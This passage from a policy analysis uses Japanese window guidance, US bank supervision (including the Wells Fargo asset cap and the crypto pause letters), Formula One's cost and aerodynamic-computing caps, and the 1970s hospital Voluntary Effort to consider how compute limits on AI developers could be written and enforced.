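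His critics replied that only part of the lending would move. When the interest rate on loans between banks falls, a bank loses less by leaving money idle, so some of the money would stay in reserves. The Bank of Japan also tended to lend less when that rate fell. It left even less room for lending to move by extending its guidance, which by 1973 covered nearly all its client institutions, including the larger foreign banks.

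Hoshi and colleagues add that lenders are not interchangeable, because a bank that knows a company well can judge its risk better than one that doesn't. They tracked the share of business loans that came from guided banks between 1971 and 1989. When this share rose unexpectedly, companies' stock of buildings and equipment grew faster for about five quarters, even after allowing for changes in the interbank rate. During the squeeze of 1979 and early 1980, insurers' lending grew quickly while bank lending slowed. Some borrowing clearly moved to the insurers, but apparently not enough to cancel the effect on investment.

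The squeeze affected some borrowers more than others. Hoshi and colleagues compared 103 manufacturers that belonged to a *keiretsu*, a group of companies tied together by trade and shareholdings, with 23 independent ones. In the fiscal years 1979 and 1980, an independent manufacturer whose cash flow fell by ¥100 cut its investment by about ¥76, compared with ¥30 in other years. Group members made no statistically clear cut, probably because their group's banks and insurers kept lending to them.

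These results do not separate the effect of the guidance from the effects of other policies. The central bank also raised its lending rate by 5.5 percentage points between April 1979 and April 1980, which would have hurt borrowers anyway. The effects were also stronger in fiscal 1979 than in fiscal 1980, although the tight guidance covered only the last three months of fiscal 1979.

Using the actual quotas for city banks, Rhodes and Yoshino (1999) found in *Window Guidance by the Bank of Japan* that banks complied closely for the first two decades and less closely in the final years. From the same quotas, they also rejected the idea that other lenders simply replaced the missing loans, most clearly for the early period, when officials tightly controlled the financial markets.

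Borrowers had far more alternatives to bank loans by the end of window guidance. Banks and insurers held 97% of Japanese corporate debt in 1970 but only 60% in 1990, because large companies had won permission to sell bonds. In a Bank of Japan review, *Effectiveness of Window Guidance and Financial Environment*, Fukumoto, Higashi and colleagues (2010) conclude that liberalisation gradually undermined the guidance by opening funding channels it did not cover. The banks opened some of these channels themselves, setting up lending companies called *jusen* partly to get around their quotas.

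Some banks also hid loans to appear within their quotas. By 1990 the biggest city banks were each taking about ¥1 trillion off their books at the end of every quarter. The central bank knew about these "latent loans". It told the banks to halve them by March 1991 and eliminate them by March 1993, which gave them more than two years to comply. Its officials had ways to punish the evasion but apparently preferred to negotiate.

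Sources disagree even on when window guidance ended. Hoshi and colleagues say Japan's central bank announced in June 1991 that it would stop using it, whereas Rhodes and Yoshino, writing later, say it formally ended in 1990. Werner (2002) notes that the bank had already announced in 1982 that it was ending direct credit controls, and warns researchers not to accept such announcements without checking what central banks do. Japan had no law letting companies ask for guidance in writing until 1993.

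### A published number without a penalty

In March 2013 three American regulators issued joint guidance on leveraged lending, which means lending to companies that already carry a lot of debt. They were the Federal Reserve; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators wrote that total debt above six times a company's yearly EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) would raise concerns in most industries.

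A company with $650 million of debt and $100 million of EBITDA would have debt of 6.5 times EBITDA. If its bankers persuaded an examiner to count $10 million of planned savings as earnings, the ratio would fall to 5.9. The threshold was public, but banks and examiners could still disagree about what counted as earnings. A bank that made the loan at 6.5 times broke no law, but an examiner could criticise the loan and mark the bank down.

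Publishing the number changed little at first. In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the regulators issued important clarifications. The regulators published answers to frequently asked questions in November 2014, almost twenty months after the original guidance. Banks may have needed clearer terms, but since the most closely watched banks responded most, the examiners' attention probably mattered too.

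The lending then moved to non-banks, such as private credit funds. Kim and colleagues did not find that these lenders had laxer policies than banks. However, non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the additional loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks. If a compute limit covered only a few developers, they could get around it in a similar way by financing a partner outside the limit and using its results.

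The guidance lost authority well before its withdrawal. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule and that the agencies should have submitted it to Congress. They never formally did so, according to American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance*. In February 2018 the head of the OCC, Joseph Otting, said that banks could lend outside the guidance as long as they stayed safe and sound. By then a bank that still kept to six times was turning down loans that one of its regulators would allow.

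On 5 December 2025 the OCC and FDIC withdrew the guidance. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) quotes the agencies calling it "overly restrictive" and reports their view that it had helped non-banks take market share. The agencies replaced it with eight general considerations. The guidance's numerical threshold no longer applies, but under the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), examiners still review how banks judge these loans and whether they hold enough reserves against losses.

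The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal, so a bank it supervised still had the six-times marker to consider, while a competitor supervised by the OCC had no number to consider. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) describes it as an open question whether the Federal Reserve's version has any legal effect.

Officials disagree about what the move to non-banks shows. Banking Dive reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees the growth of private credit as a sign that regulators overburdened banks. Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chair, has pointed out that some private lenders are highly indebted and closely connected to banks. Bessent's view supports dropping the limit, while Gruenberg's could equally support extending it to everyone who makes the same loans.

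### Confidential agreements and the pause letters

American examiners who find a problem usually raise it in private first. They can ask the bank's directors to sign a memorandum of understanding, which lists what the bank will fix and may restrict its growth until it does. Regulators do not normally publish these memoranda, and they generally forbid banks to disclose confidential supervisory information. They treat the memoranda as informal, so they cannot fine a bank simply for breaking one. But a dissatisfied regulator can start formal proceedings or refuse to approve a merger.

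The FDIC used a less formal method with banks that dealt in crypto or wanted to. Between March 2022 and May 2023, it sent letters asking a number of them to pause or not expand this business while it reviewed the risks. In one letter, the agency asked the bank to "pause all crypto asset-related activity" until it had decided what it expected of banks. The FDIC's inspector general reported in October 2023 that the agency had not set a timetable for its reviews or defined what would end them. A bank that received such a letter therefore could not plan for the end of the pause, and it had no final decision to challenge.

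The letters became public because a research firm working for Coinbase, a crypto exchange, sued the FDIC under the Freedom of Information Act in 2024. The agency released 23 heavily redacted letters that December, then less redacted copies after the judge objected. In February 2025, under new leadership, it published another 175 documents on its supervision of crypto business.

Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, said that the agency had answered banks' requests with repeated demands for information, months of silence or instructions to stop, and that most banks had given up. He had criticised his predecessors' policy before taking over, so he was not a neutral judge. His predecessors also had reasons for caution. Crypto prices collapsed in 2022, the exchange FTX went bankrupt that November, and several crypto companies had falsely claimed that the FDIC insured their customers'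 money.

### The disputed limit on crypto deposits

Critics of the regulators also allege an unwritten limit on how much money banks could hold for crypto companies. The investor Nic Carter, relying on unnamed insiders, has claimed that officials told Silvergate, a California bank, to limit crypto customers' deposits to 15% of all its deposits. Coinbase has sought government records of such a cap.

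A cap on crypto deposits at 15% of total deposits would have ended Silvergate's business. In September 2022 the bank held $13.2 billion of deposits, of which $11.9 billion came from crypto customers. With $1.3 billion from everyone else, it could have kept only about $230 million of crypto deposits. Silvergate's holding company later told a bankruptcy court that regulators had made clear in early 2023 that they would not tolerate banks with large concentrations of crypto customers.

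The regulators denied forcing banks to drop these customers. In January 2023 the three federal agencies stated that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any particular class of customer, but they also expressed serious concerns about banks that concentrated on crypto, so each side can quote the statement. Silvergate might have closed without any instruction from an official. It lost about $8 billion in crypto customers' deposits in a single quarter after FTX failed, and had to sell securities at a loss to cover the withdrawals.

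Signature Bank in New York had announced in December 2022 that it would cut its crypto deposits to less than a fifth of the total, and its executives spoke of going down to 15%. Outsiders cannot tell whether they were following an official's wishes or had concluded on their own that such deposits could disappear quickly. The pause letters do not settle the dispute, because they mainly concern services banks wanted to offer, not the share of deposits they could accept from crypto companies. Regulators may have criticised the concentration of deposits without setting a number, and bankers may have understood the criticism as a specific limit. Without a written record, both Carter's account and the regulators' denial are hard to test.

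### When a bank's promise becomes enforceable

Most of the formal powers that back these private requests come from 12 U.S.C. 1818. It lets a regulator start proceedings against a bank for an unsafe or unsound practice or for breaking a law or regulation. The regulator can also act if the bank breaks a written agreement with it, or a condition the regulator imposed in writing when approving an application. The regulator can issue a cease-and-desist order after a hearing or with the bank's consent, and the statute expressly allows the order to restrict the bank's growth.

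Fines for breaking a condition or agreement also depend on its being in writing. A bank that violates a law, a final order, a written condition or a written agreement can be fined up to $5,000 a day. For the worst knowing violations, the maximum is $1 million a day or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever is less. Inflation adjustments have since multiplied both dollar amounts by about two and a half.

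Suppose a bank's chief executive tells an examiner by telephone that the bank will not double its loans this year, and the bank then doubles them. The statute provides no penalty for breaking the spoken promise, so the examiner must show that the new lending was unsafe or broke some other rule. If the bank had made the same promise in a written agreement under the statute, the examiner would need to show only that the loans had doubled.

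Congress also requires a regulator to publish any written agreement that it can enforce, unless the regulator decides that publication would be contrary to the public interest. The regulator must publish final orders too, and can delay publication only if it would seriously threaten the bank's safety, and only for a reasonable time.

| Instrument | Penalty for the breach itself | Publication of the terms |
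|---|---|---|
| Spoken request | No | No |
| General guidance | No | Yes |
| Memorandum of understanding | No | Not normally |
| Written condition on an approval | Yes | Normally |
| Written agreement under the statute | Yes | Yes, unless contrary to the public interest |
| Final cease-and-desist order | Yes | Yes, sometimes after a delay |

A regulator who wants a private limit must therefore usually give up the power to fine a bank for breaking it. She can still start with a memorandum and issue a public order if the bank does not cooperate. This sequence works only because the bank knows she can issue the order.

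### The Wells Fargo asset cap

The best-known order of this kind limited the size of Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks. In 2016 regulators announced that its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank later raised the estimate to 3.5 million. The Federal Reserve issued the order on 2 February 2018, with the bank's consent. The order required better board oversight and risk control. Until the Federal Reserve was satisfied with the changes, Wells Fargo's total assets could not exceed their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion.

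The Federal Reserve took the starting figure from a form that large banking groups already filed every quarter, then compared it with the bank's average assets over the current quarter and the one before. A limit that applied only on the last day of each quarter would have left room for the trick that Japanese banks used to hide their latent loans. Averaging also kept a sudden event from causing a breach. At the end of March 2020, after companies had drawn on their credit lines at the start of the pandemic, Wells Fargo held about $1.98 trillion of assets, but its two-quarter average was still within the cap.

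Total assets are easy to check, but they are a crude measure of what the bank does. A safe government bond counts as much as a risky loan of the same value. A $1 billion cash deposit also adds $1 billion to the bank's assets, so Wells Fargo turned away some large corporate deposits to keep room for more profitable business. It could also expand services that earned fees without adding much to its assets, such as advising on mergers.

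During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve adjusted a formal order within days. On 5 April 2020 Wells Fargo said the cap would limit its lending under a new government programme for small businesses to $10 billion. Three days later the Federal Reserve excluded loans under that programme and one other from the cap. It also required the bank to give its profits from them to the Treasury or to non-profit organisations that supported small businesses. The change and the reasons for it were public, and the bank had no financial reason to seek a wider exception. The speed matters for AI because the need to react quickly is one of the main arguments for leaving a limit unwritten.

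Wells Fargo's managers at first planned to operate under the cap into 2019, but the Federal Reserve lifted it only on 3 June 2025, after the bank had strengthened its controls and completed the required independent reviews. Other parts of the order stayed in force at the time. In March 2025 Wells Fargo still held about $1.95 trillion of assets, while its largest rival, JPMorgan Chase, had grown from about $2.5 trillion to $4.4 trillion since the end of 2017. Consumer prices had risen by about 30% in the same period, so the fixed limit became tighter each year in real terms. A fixed dollar limit on compute would become looser as chips improved, because each dollar would buy more computation.

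Wells Fargo clearly stayed within the limit, but it is less clear how far the cap caused the reforms, because the bank also changed its chief executive in 2019 and faced orders from other regulators. Lost growth gave the new managers a strong reason to finish the work, but customers still had to wait seven years, a long time, for the bank to fix its controls. The cap did not restrain banking as a whole, since customers could move to JPMorgan. That was not a problem for an order aimed at one bank's conduct, but it would be for a government that tried to slow AI development by capping a single developer.

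### Changes to informal supervision in 2025 and 2026

The argument over crypto led to restrictions on bank examiners. In March 2025 the FDIC told banks they no longer needed its prior approval for legal crypto activities. The OCC stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity about a customer would harm the bank, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. Critics had complained that examiners could use reputation risk against almost any unpopular but lawful business. An executive order in August 2025 directed regulators to remove the concept from their guidance and examination manuals.

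In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed to write the change into their regulations. The proposal would bar them from ordering or informally encouraging a bank to close an account because of a customer's political or religious views, or lawful business that officials disliked. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule.

The OCC and FDIC also proposed a definition of "unsafe or unsound practice", a term that 12 U.S.C. 1818 does not define. A practice would generally have to depart from prudent standards and have caused, or be likely to cause, material harm to the bank's finances. They would apply a similar test to "matters requiring attention", the private written findings that examiners use to tell a bank's managers to fix a problem. Examiners could still suggest fixes for smaller problems but could not require the bank to make them.

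Supporters of the change want banks to know which requests they can refuse. Michael Barr, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve until early 2025, has warned that weaker supervision would let problems grow until it was too late to correct them. Both sides can cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. When it collapsed, the bank had 31 open findings from its examiners, about three times as many as similar banks. Its assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. The examiners had documented many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. Supporters can argue that the long list of findings distracted everyone from the few that mattered, while Barr can argue that the examiners needed to act sooner and more forcefully.

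### What an AI regulator would have to add

Informal pressure worked best in Japan when the central bank received regular figures from every bank, controlled money the banks needed each quarter, and dealt with borrowers who had few other lenders. American examiners have access to banks' books and powers over mergers and new activities. An official who telephones an AI developer usually has neither such information nor such power. American law does not require a licence to train a model, and export licences and government contracts give the official influence only over companies that want them. Evaluators embedded in a developer would be the closest equivalent to resident bank examiners, but they work there by agreement and cannot withhold approval for its next data centre.

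A legislature could copy the most useful part of the banking statute without choosing a compute limit itself. It could make any written agreement between a developer and a designated agency enforceable by daily fines, require the agency to publish the agreement unless it gave a reason not to, and let the agency inspect the developer's records. The private note the official sent after her call could then become the draft of a binding agreement within days, if the developer agreed to sign it. To get an unwilling developer to sign, the agency would also need the power to impose an order, as Wells Fargo's regulator had when it sought the bank's consent.

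## Formula One: a failed agreement between teams and an audited cap

American bank regulators' orders rest on a statute, but Formula One has limited the spending and computing of rival engineering firms without one. It is a private championship in which eleven teams design and race their own cars under rules set by the FIA (Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile), the governing body of world motorsport. The teams first tried to limit themselves through a written agreement. The FIA later imposed its own limits and checked whether the teams complied.

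### The Resource Restriction Agreement

In 2009 the FIA's president, Max Mosley, proposed capping each team's yearly spending. The teams revolted, and according to Autosport, Ferrari's president used the Formula One Teams' Association (FOTA) to campaign for a breakaway series. But the teams also wanted to save money. *FOTA's Roadmap for the Future of Formula One*, published by BMW Group, lists the association's proposals, which included cheaper engines and a 50% cut in spending on aerodynamic development. The dispute ended in a pact among the teams, the Resource Restriction Agreement.

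Nextgen-Auto's *New F1 cost cutting deal slackened for future* reports that the agreement limited each team to €40 million of outside services and 350 staff in 2010. The limits for 2011 were to be €20 million and 280 staff, but the teams raised them to €30 million and 315 before they took effect. In return, they extended the agreement from 2012 to 2017. It also covered staff at races, track testing, wind tunnels and computer simulations of airflow, according to Auto123. FOTA's chairman, Martin Whitmarsh, said there had been a danger that the teams would not extend the agreement, so they may have loosened the limits to keep every team in.

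Enforcing those numbers was harder. Apparently no independent body could both inspect a team's accounts and punish it. FOTA could not take away championship points or stop a car from racing, and any team it accused would have been one of its own members.

Rivals suspected Red Bull, which won both championship titles in 2010 and 2011, of exceeding the limits. Its team principal, Christian Horner, told RaceFans that the team was "under the spotlight" because of its success. No ruling appears to have followed. Horner also argued that a limit should cover the engine as well as the rest of the car. Red Bull bought its engines from Renault, while Ferrari and Mercedes built their own, so a limit that left engines out would have favored those two.

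After talks failed at the Brazilian Grand Prix, Ferrari and Red Bull gave notice in December 2011 that they would leave FOTA, as Autosport's *Ferrari and Red Bull Racing withdraw from FOTA* reported. All the other teams except Hispania were members, according to Motorsport Week. Red Bull said it was still committed to finding a way to save costs. But FOTA had lost the champion team and its most famous one, and the remaining members had to decide whether to limit their spending when two of their strongest rivals might not. FOTA dissolved in 2014, three years before the agreement was due to end.

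Ferrari and Red Bull lost little by leaving the agreement, because they kept their places in the championship. Unlike the two sides in the telephone example, neither of whom could prove what the other had agreed to, the teams had a text with headcounts and euro amounts. Their agreement failed because nobody could police it or impose a serious penalty for leaving.

### The cost cap

The FIA's cost cap took effect in 2021, at $145 million per team. By 2025 the base had fallen to $135 million for 21 races, plus $1.8 million for each additional race and an adjustment for inflation, according to Mint's *Williams broke Formula 1's spending limit by £627,000*. The cap for 2026 is $215 million for up to 24 races. Much of the increase is because the cap now counts yearly depreciation on the teams' facilities.

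The FIA's *Section D* (2026), the financial part of its regulations, excludes 27 categories of costs from the cap. They include marketing, property, legal and finance work, and the pay of drivers and the three other highest-paid people. A team can therefore pay its drivers any amount, but most of its engineers' pay counts toward the cap.

The regulations also deal with several accounting tricks that could undermine a spending limit on AI developers. If a parent company charges a team £1 million for work with a fair value of £3 million, the team must count £3 million. Research costs count in the year the team incurs them, even if its own accounts spread them over several years. Teams must depreciate equipment in equal yearly amounts and assume it will be worth nothing at the end of its useful life.

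Every year the team principal, chief executive, finance chief and technical director must each sign a declaration that the team's report is complete and accurate. The team's controlling owner must sign for the part that describes which companies the report covers. The audit firm that signs the team's annual accounts adds its own assessment. Teams must keep their records, including employees' emails, for five reporting periods. The FIA's Cost Cap Administration reviews the reports, and can hire its own auditors and compare the teams' figures to find anomalies. A team can also file a complaint about a rival.

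If a team is unsure how a rule applies, its finance chief can ask the Administration in writing. The Administration must reply in writing and send the other teams a summary. Teams may not rely on anything it tells them only orally. Under a similar rule for AI developers, a chief executive told by phone that experiments did not count as training compute would know to get the answer in writing.

The penalty depends on the type of breach:

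| Breach | Definition in the 2026 rules | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | An inaccurate or incomplete report, or another failure to follow the rules | A fine |
| Non-submission | No complete report by the deadline or any extension | Loss of points in the teams' championship |
| Minor overspend | Less than 2% over the cap | A fine, and possibly sporting penalties such as less testing |
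| Material overspend | 2% or more over the cap | Loss of points and a fine, with exclusion from the championship possible |

Until the 2025 season, the threshold between a minor and a material overspend was 5% of the cap. Under the original cap, a team could have overspent by $7.2 million and committed only a minor breach.

The Administration can settle procedural and minor breaches through an Accepted Breach Agreement. The team admits the breach, pays the cost of the investigation and gives up its right to appeal, and the Administration publishes a summary. The settlement cannot include a points deduction. A panel of judges decides more serious breaches and any case that is not settled. A team that misses the deadline for paying a fine cannot compete until it pays.

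### Red Bull's 2021 overspend

Red Bull was the first team that the FIA found to have exceeded the cap. In its report for 2021, the team had accounted incorrectly for £5,607,000 of costs, according to Motor Sport Magazine. Once the FIA added these, Red Bull was £1,864,000 over the cap. The team had therefore reported spending about £3.7 million less than the cap.

The size of Red Bull's overspend depended on how a tax credit was treated. Autosport reported the FIA's statement that if Red Bull had correctly treated the credit, worth about £1.4 million, it would have exceeded the cap by only £432,652, or 0.37%, rather than 1.6%. Either overspend would be a minor breach, but the smaller one seems much more like an accident. The 2026 rules no longer let teams deduct government credits for research and development, which would probably prevent a dispute like this.

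Red Bull at first fiercely denied exceeding the cap, according to *Red Bull handed $7m fine, aero testing reduction for cost cap breach*. The team then negotiated a settlement, which the FIA published on 28 October 2022. Red Bull paid a $7 million fine and lost 10% of its aerodynamic testing for a year. As champion, it was already limited to 70% of the standard amount, so its allowance fell to 63%.

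The fine was more than three times the overspend. But a team may value a title far more than either sum, and small amounts can matter in a close season. Max Verstappen of Red Bull had beaten Lewis Hamilton of Mercedes to the 2021 drivers' title on the final lap of the final race. Hamilton said he could have won it if Mercedes had been able to spend another £300,000 on its car. BreakingNews.ie noted that Red Bull avoided the risk of losing points by settling. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, so the testing cut did not visibly hold it back.

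The FIA's main weakness was the punishment. It examined the accounts, found millions of pounds of errors and calculated the overspend to the pound, but its decision came ten months after the season ended and did not change the result.

### The 2025 accounts

The latest review, of spending in 2025, took almost eight months. Sky Sport's *Formula 1, sanzionate Williams e Alpine per violazioni del budget cap 2025* (2026) reprints the FIA's announcement of 25 November 2026. Nine of the eleven teams had complied, along with all five engine makers, which have their own cap. Alpine had stayed under the cap but made errors in its report. Williams had overspent by £627,000, or 0.48%.

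*Why Williams breached the 2025 F1 cost cap* (Boxall-Legge, 2026) traces most of this overspend to a reorganisation. Williams moved £27.8 million of assets and liabilities into a new partnership and treated the expense as legal and financial work, which the cap excludes. The FIA decided that moving supply contracts from one company to another was procurement, which counts towards the cap. James Vowles, the team principal, said the rules were not clear "in black and white" on the point. Williams and the FIA read the rules differently even though they list 27 categories of exclusions, but the FIA had the authority to settle the question.

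Williams accepted a fine and lost 1.5 percentage points of its testing allowance for a year. In *Williams explains how it broke the F1 cost cap in 2025*, Vowles estimates that the lost testing is worth less than a third of one place in the championship. The penalty was probably proportionate to an honest mistake, and the FIA found no evidence that Williams had sought an advantage. But because the FIA did not publish the amount of the fine, rivals cannot compare it with Red Bull's.

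The regulator cannot always tell whether spending should count toward the cap. Before 2026, the cap exempted engine replacements made for reliability but not those made for speed. GrandPrix247's *FIA* quotes Nikolas Tombazis, the federation's single-seater director, as saying "We don't feel we have the expertise" to dispute a team's explanation. He called this a weakness that the 2026 rules would resolve. An AI regulator that exempted safety research would have the same trouble disputing a developer's claim that an experiment was about safety.

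### The limit on aerodynamic computing

Teams test the shape of a car in wind tunnels and with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), software that simulates how air flows around it. The FIA's *Section F* (2026) limits both. It measures the computing behind a simulation in allocation unit hours (AUh):

AUh = NCU × NSS × CCF ÷ 3,600

- NCU is the number of processor cores that the simulation uses.
- NSS is how long it runs, in seconds, including the time the cores spend exchanging data.
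- CCF is the processor's peak clock frequency during the run, in gigahertz. If the team uses a faster "turbo" mode or overclocks the processor, the higher frequency counts.
- Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

For example, a simulation that runs for two hours on 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz uses

1,000 × 7,200 × 3 ÷ 3,600 = 6,000 AUh.

The standard limit is 6 million AUh in each of the year's six testing periods, which last eight to ten weeks. That is enough for a thousand of these simulations, or about 1,500 such cores running continuously for eight weeks. A separate limit allows 2,000 new car shapes per period, so a team that tries them all can use an average of only 3,000 AUh on each.

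A team's allowance depends on its position in the championship. The champion gets 70% of the standard amount, and each place further down adds five percentage points:

| Championship position | Share of the standard limit | Computing per period | New shapes per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 4.2 million AUh | 1,400 |
| 3rd | 80% | 4.8 million AUh | 1,600 |
| 7th | 100% | 6 million AUh | 2,000 |
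| 10th or lower, or a new team | 115% | 6.9 million AUh | 2,300 |

A team's allowance depends on the previous year's final standings for the first three periods and on the current standings for the last three. McLaren, the 2025 champion, therefore began 2026 with 1,400 shapes per period, while Red Bull, which finished third, had 1,600, according to RacingNews365.

The formula resembles the hardware method for estimating AI training compute but leaves out utilisation, so time that a team's cores spend waiting for data still counts. Auditors therefore do not have to estimate how fully the processors were used, and teams have a reason to write efficient software. The formula also ignores how many operations a core completes in each clock cycle, so a newer processor can do more work for the same AUh. The FIA revises the limits periodically and requires that any hardware a team uses be available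 to all the others. Teams cannot yet use graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, for these calculations, but the FIA plans to allow them from 2028.

The computing limit covers only the "solver", the program that calculates the airflow. The FIA classes machine learning on the results as a later stage, so a team can apparently train a model on its old simulations without using its allowance. If the model then predicted the airflow around a new shape, the FIA might count that as another simulation. Teams have had a strong reason to look for such methods ever since the limit made ordinary simulations scarce.

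Teams cannot avoid the limit by sending the work elsewhere. A simulation counts if a contractor or related company runs it for the team, or if an outsider runs it for its own purposes and gives the team the results. An AI rule written this way would cover training data that a friendly company generated on its own chips and gave to a developer.

Each team must name the computers it uses and report its testing within 14 days of the end of each testing period. It must keep the digital shape used in every simulation for two years, with enough data for an inspector to trace each result. The FIA arranges independent inspections of the facilities. For engine tests, it requires a photograph of the test bench every ten minutes.

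A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from later allowances. If it used 6.1 million AUh when its limit was 6 million, its next limit would be no more than 5 million. If computing is worth the same in both periods, this penalty deters any team that expects more than a one-in-ten chance of being caught. Under the same rule, an AI developer that exceeded an annual limit by 10% would lose the whole of the next year's allowance.

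The FIA also requires all teams to close their factories for about two weeks in July or August and for nine days from 24 December. During these shutdowns, teams may not run simulations, design parts or ask suppliers to do so. An earlier ban prevented teams from using wind tunnels or CFD to develop the main areas of their 2026 cars until January 2025, as The Race's *How F1's aero development ban for 2026 cars will work* explains.

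### What AI regulators could copy

Like Formula One, frontier AI has only a few leading competitors, and they watch each other closely. A small regulator could get to know them all and compare their reports. Formula One's compute rules would be the best to copy, because the FIA gets the figures within two weeks of the end of each period. An eight-month review of last year's accounts would be too slow, since a developer can train a new model in that time.

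Formula One also shows that written rules can be revised often. The FIA approved the ninth version of its 2026 operational regulations in June 2026. It can change them this often because it is the championship's only regulator, whereas an AI developer in the United States may answer to several federal agencies and states.

The cap can be enforced because teams want to race. To compete, each team must accept the financial rules and their penalties, and a team that rejects them has no other championship of the same standing to enter. An AI developer can train a model without joining anything, so a government would first have to pass a licensing law to get similar power, and that law would not reach developers abroad.

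The teams also lose less from a shared limit than AI developers would. Spectators want close racing and hardly notice if every car is half a second slower, so a cap can save all the teams money without driving away their audience. But customers of AI companies notice when models improve more slowly. Anthropic's spending commitments of about $895 billion are also more than 4,000 times one team's cap for 2026, and a $7 million fine would be negligible for a company of that size.

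The cap still has critics in the sport, including Vowles, who argues that identical limits can protect the leading teams because smaller ones cannot spend enough to catch up (Fakti.bg, *Two teams breached Formula 1 financial rules*). The sliding scale partly addresses this by allowing the leading teams less testing. A similar scale for AI would restrict the most advanced developer most, which is attractive if its models are the most dangerous.

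But the scale needs a ranking that everyone accepts. Formula One teams build cars to the same technical rules and race them in public about two dozen times a year, while AI developers build models for different purposes and disagree about how to measure them. No team would deliberately finish tenth to get more simulations, because it would lose prize money and prestige, but an AI developer could hide its best model from the tests, keep using it for research, and get the larger allowance.

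## Hospitals and car makers: promises made under threat of a law

Formula One's teams wrote their own agreement after the FIA threatened them with a budget cap. Whole industries have made similar promises while legislators considered binding limits, much as AI companies have signed pledges during debates about regulating them. If a company promises restraint mainly to prevent a law, it has less to lose by breaking the promise once the law is no longer likely.

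### The American hospitals' Voluntary Effort

In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter proposed a law that would have capped growth in hospitals' inpatient revenue at about 9% in its first year. Hospital spending had grown by 19.1% in 1976. That December, with the bill still before Congress, associations of hospitals and doctors launched a campaign called the Voluntary Effort. It aimed to cut spending growth by two percentage points a year, from 15.6% in 1977 to 13.6% in 1978 and 11.6% in 1979. Its other goals included no net increase in hospital beds and less new capital investment (Lundy 1983, *Hospital Cost Containment*).

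Committees in each state ran the campaign. Some reviewed hospitals' budgets and others only passed on information, according to the Congressional Budget Office study *Controlling Rising Hospital Costs* (Ginsburg and Wilson, 1979). A hospital could ignore its committee without being fined.

| Year | Growth in hospital spending | Rise in consumer prices | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 19.1% | 5.8% | 12.6% |
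| 1977 | 15.6% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 1978 | 12.8% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| 1979 | 13.4% | 11.3% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| 1981 | 18.7% | 10.4% | 7.5% |

The spending figures up to 1978 come from Ginsburg and Wilson, and those for 1980 and 1981 from Lundy. The 1979 figure is less certain because it comes from FEE, a free-market foundation that opposed controls.

Hospitals beat their target in 1978 and missed it in 1979. When they set the targets, the Congressional Budget Office expected consumer prices to rise by 6% in 1979. At that rate, the 1979 target of 11.6% growth would have meant about 5% after inflation. Prices rose almost twice as fast as forecast, so hospitals broke the promise as written but grew more slowly after inflation than the target had implied.

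Carter's bill had meanwhile become much milder. The 1979 version set a voluntary guideline, which Ginsburg and Wilson estimated at 12.9% for that year, with mandatory controls as a backup. If hospitals across the country together met the guideline, all of them would be exempt for the following year. If they exceeded it, the government would check each state, and then each hospital in the states that had exceeded their own guidelines. Only hospitals that failed this last test would have their revenue per admission capped.

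On 15 November 1979 the House voted 234 to 166 to replace the bill with voluntary goals and a commission to monitor them (Voteview, *96th Congress > House > Vote 593*). The Senate never voted on Carter's version. In the Miller Center's *Jimmy Carter and the hospital industry*, Carter's aide Anne Wexler says the opposition was so strong because local bank presidents and other community leaders sat on hospital boards, and members of the House listened to them.

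### How much of the slowdown came from the promise

Ginsburg and Wilson estimated that hospital spending would have grown by 13.9% in 1978 without the Voluntary Effort, instead of 12.8%, and that the campaign saved about $0.6 billion that year. Their statistical models allowed for other influences on spending, such as the prices hospitals paid, insurance coverage and state controls. They still put the chance that the campaign had no effect at between one in six and one in three.

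The associations had urged every hospital in the country to join, so there was no comparison group. Spending growth had also begun to fall during 1977, before the campaign started.

The bill gave hospitals another reason to economise. It would have measured growth from 1976, so a hospital that let its costs rise in 1977 was more likely to hit the ceiling later. Ginsburg and Wilson tried to separate this effect from the campaign's by treating April 1977 to July 1978 as a period of special threat. The period ended when a House committee rejected the first bill. They predicted that hospitals would probably relax their efforts to hold down costs if Congress rejected controls altogether.

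In *Rate Regulation as a Strategy for Hospital Cost Control*, Sloan (1983) used data up to 1980 on private non-profit hospitals in 48 states and the District of Columbia. He found that the Voluntary Effort reduced the cost of each admission about as much as established mandatory state programmes did. He reports general agreement that the campaign worked only as long as hospitals feared a federal law, and says it had been in disarray since 1980. However, his estimate compares the campaign's years with other years, so it could include the effects of other national changes at the same time.

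The table suggests that the threat faded gradually. After adjusting for inflation, spending growth stayed low in 1980, although unadjusted growth appears to have rebounded as soon as the House rejected the bill. Adjusted growth rebounded only in 1981, when Ronald Reagan, who preferred competition to controls, became president. Hospitals may have feared that Carter would try again if he won a second term. Ginsburg and Wilson had also expected some savings to outlast the bill, because hospitals sign wage contracts and order equipment well in advance.

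Spending can also rebound after legally binding limits end, so a rebound does not prove that promises are weaker than laws. The federal government controlled hospital prices from 1971 to 1974 as part of a wider programme against inflation. Hospital spending grew by about 12% in both 1972 and 1973, then by 16% in 1974, when the controls ended, and 17.5% in 1975.

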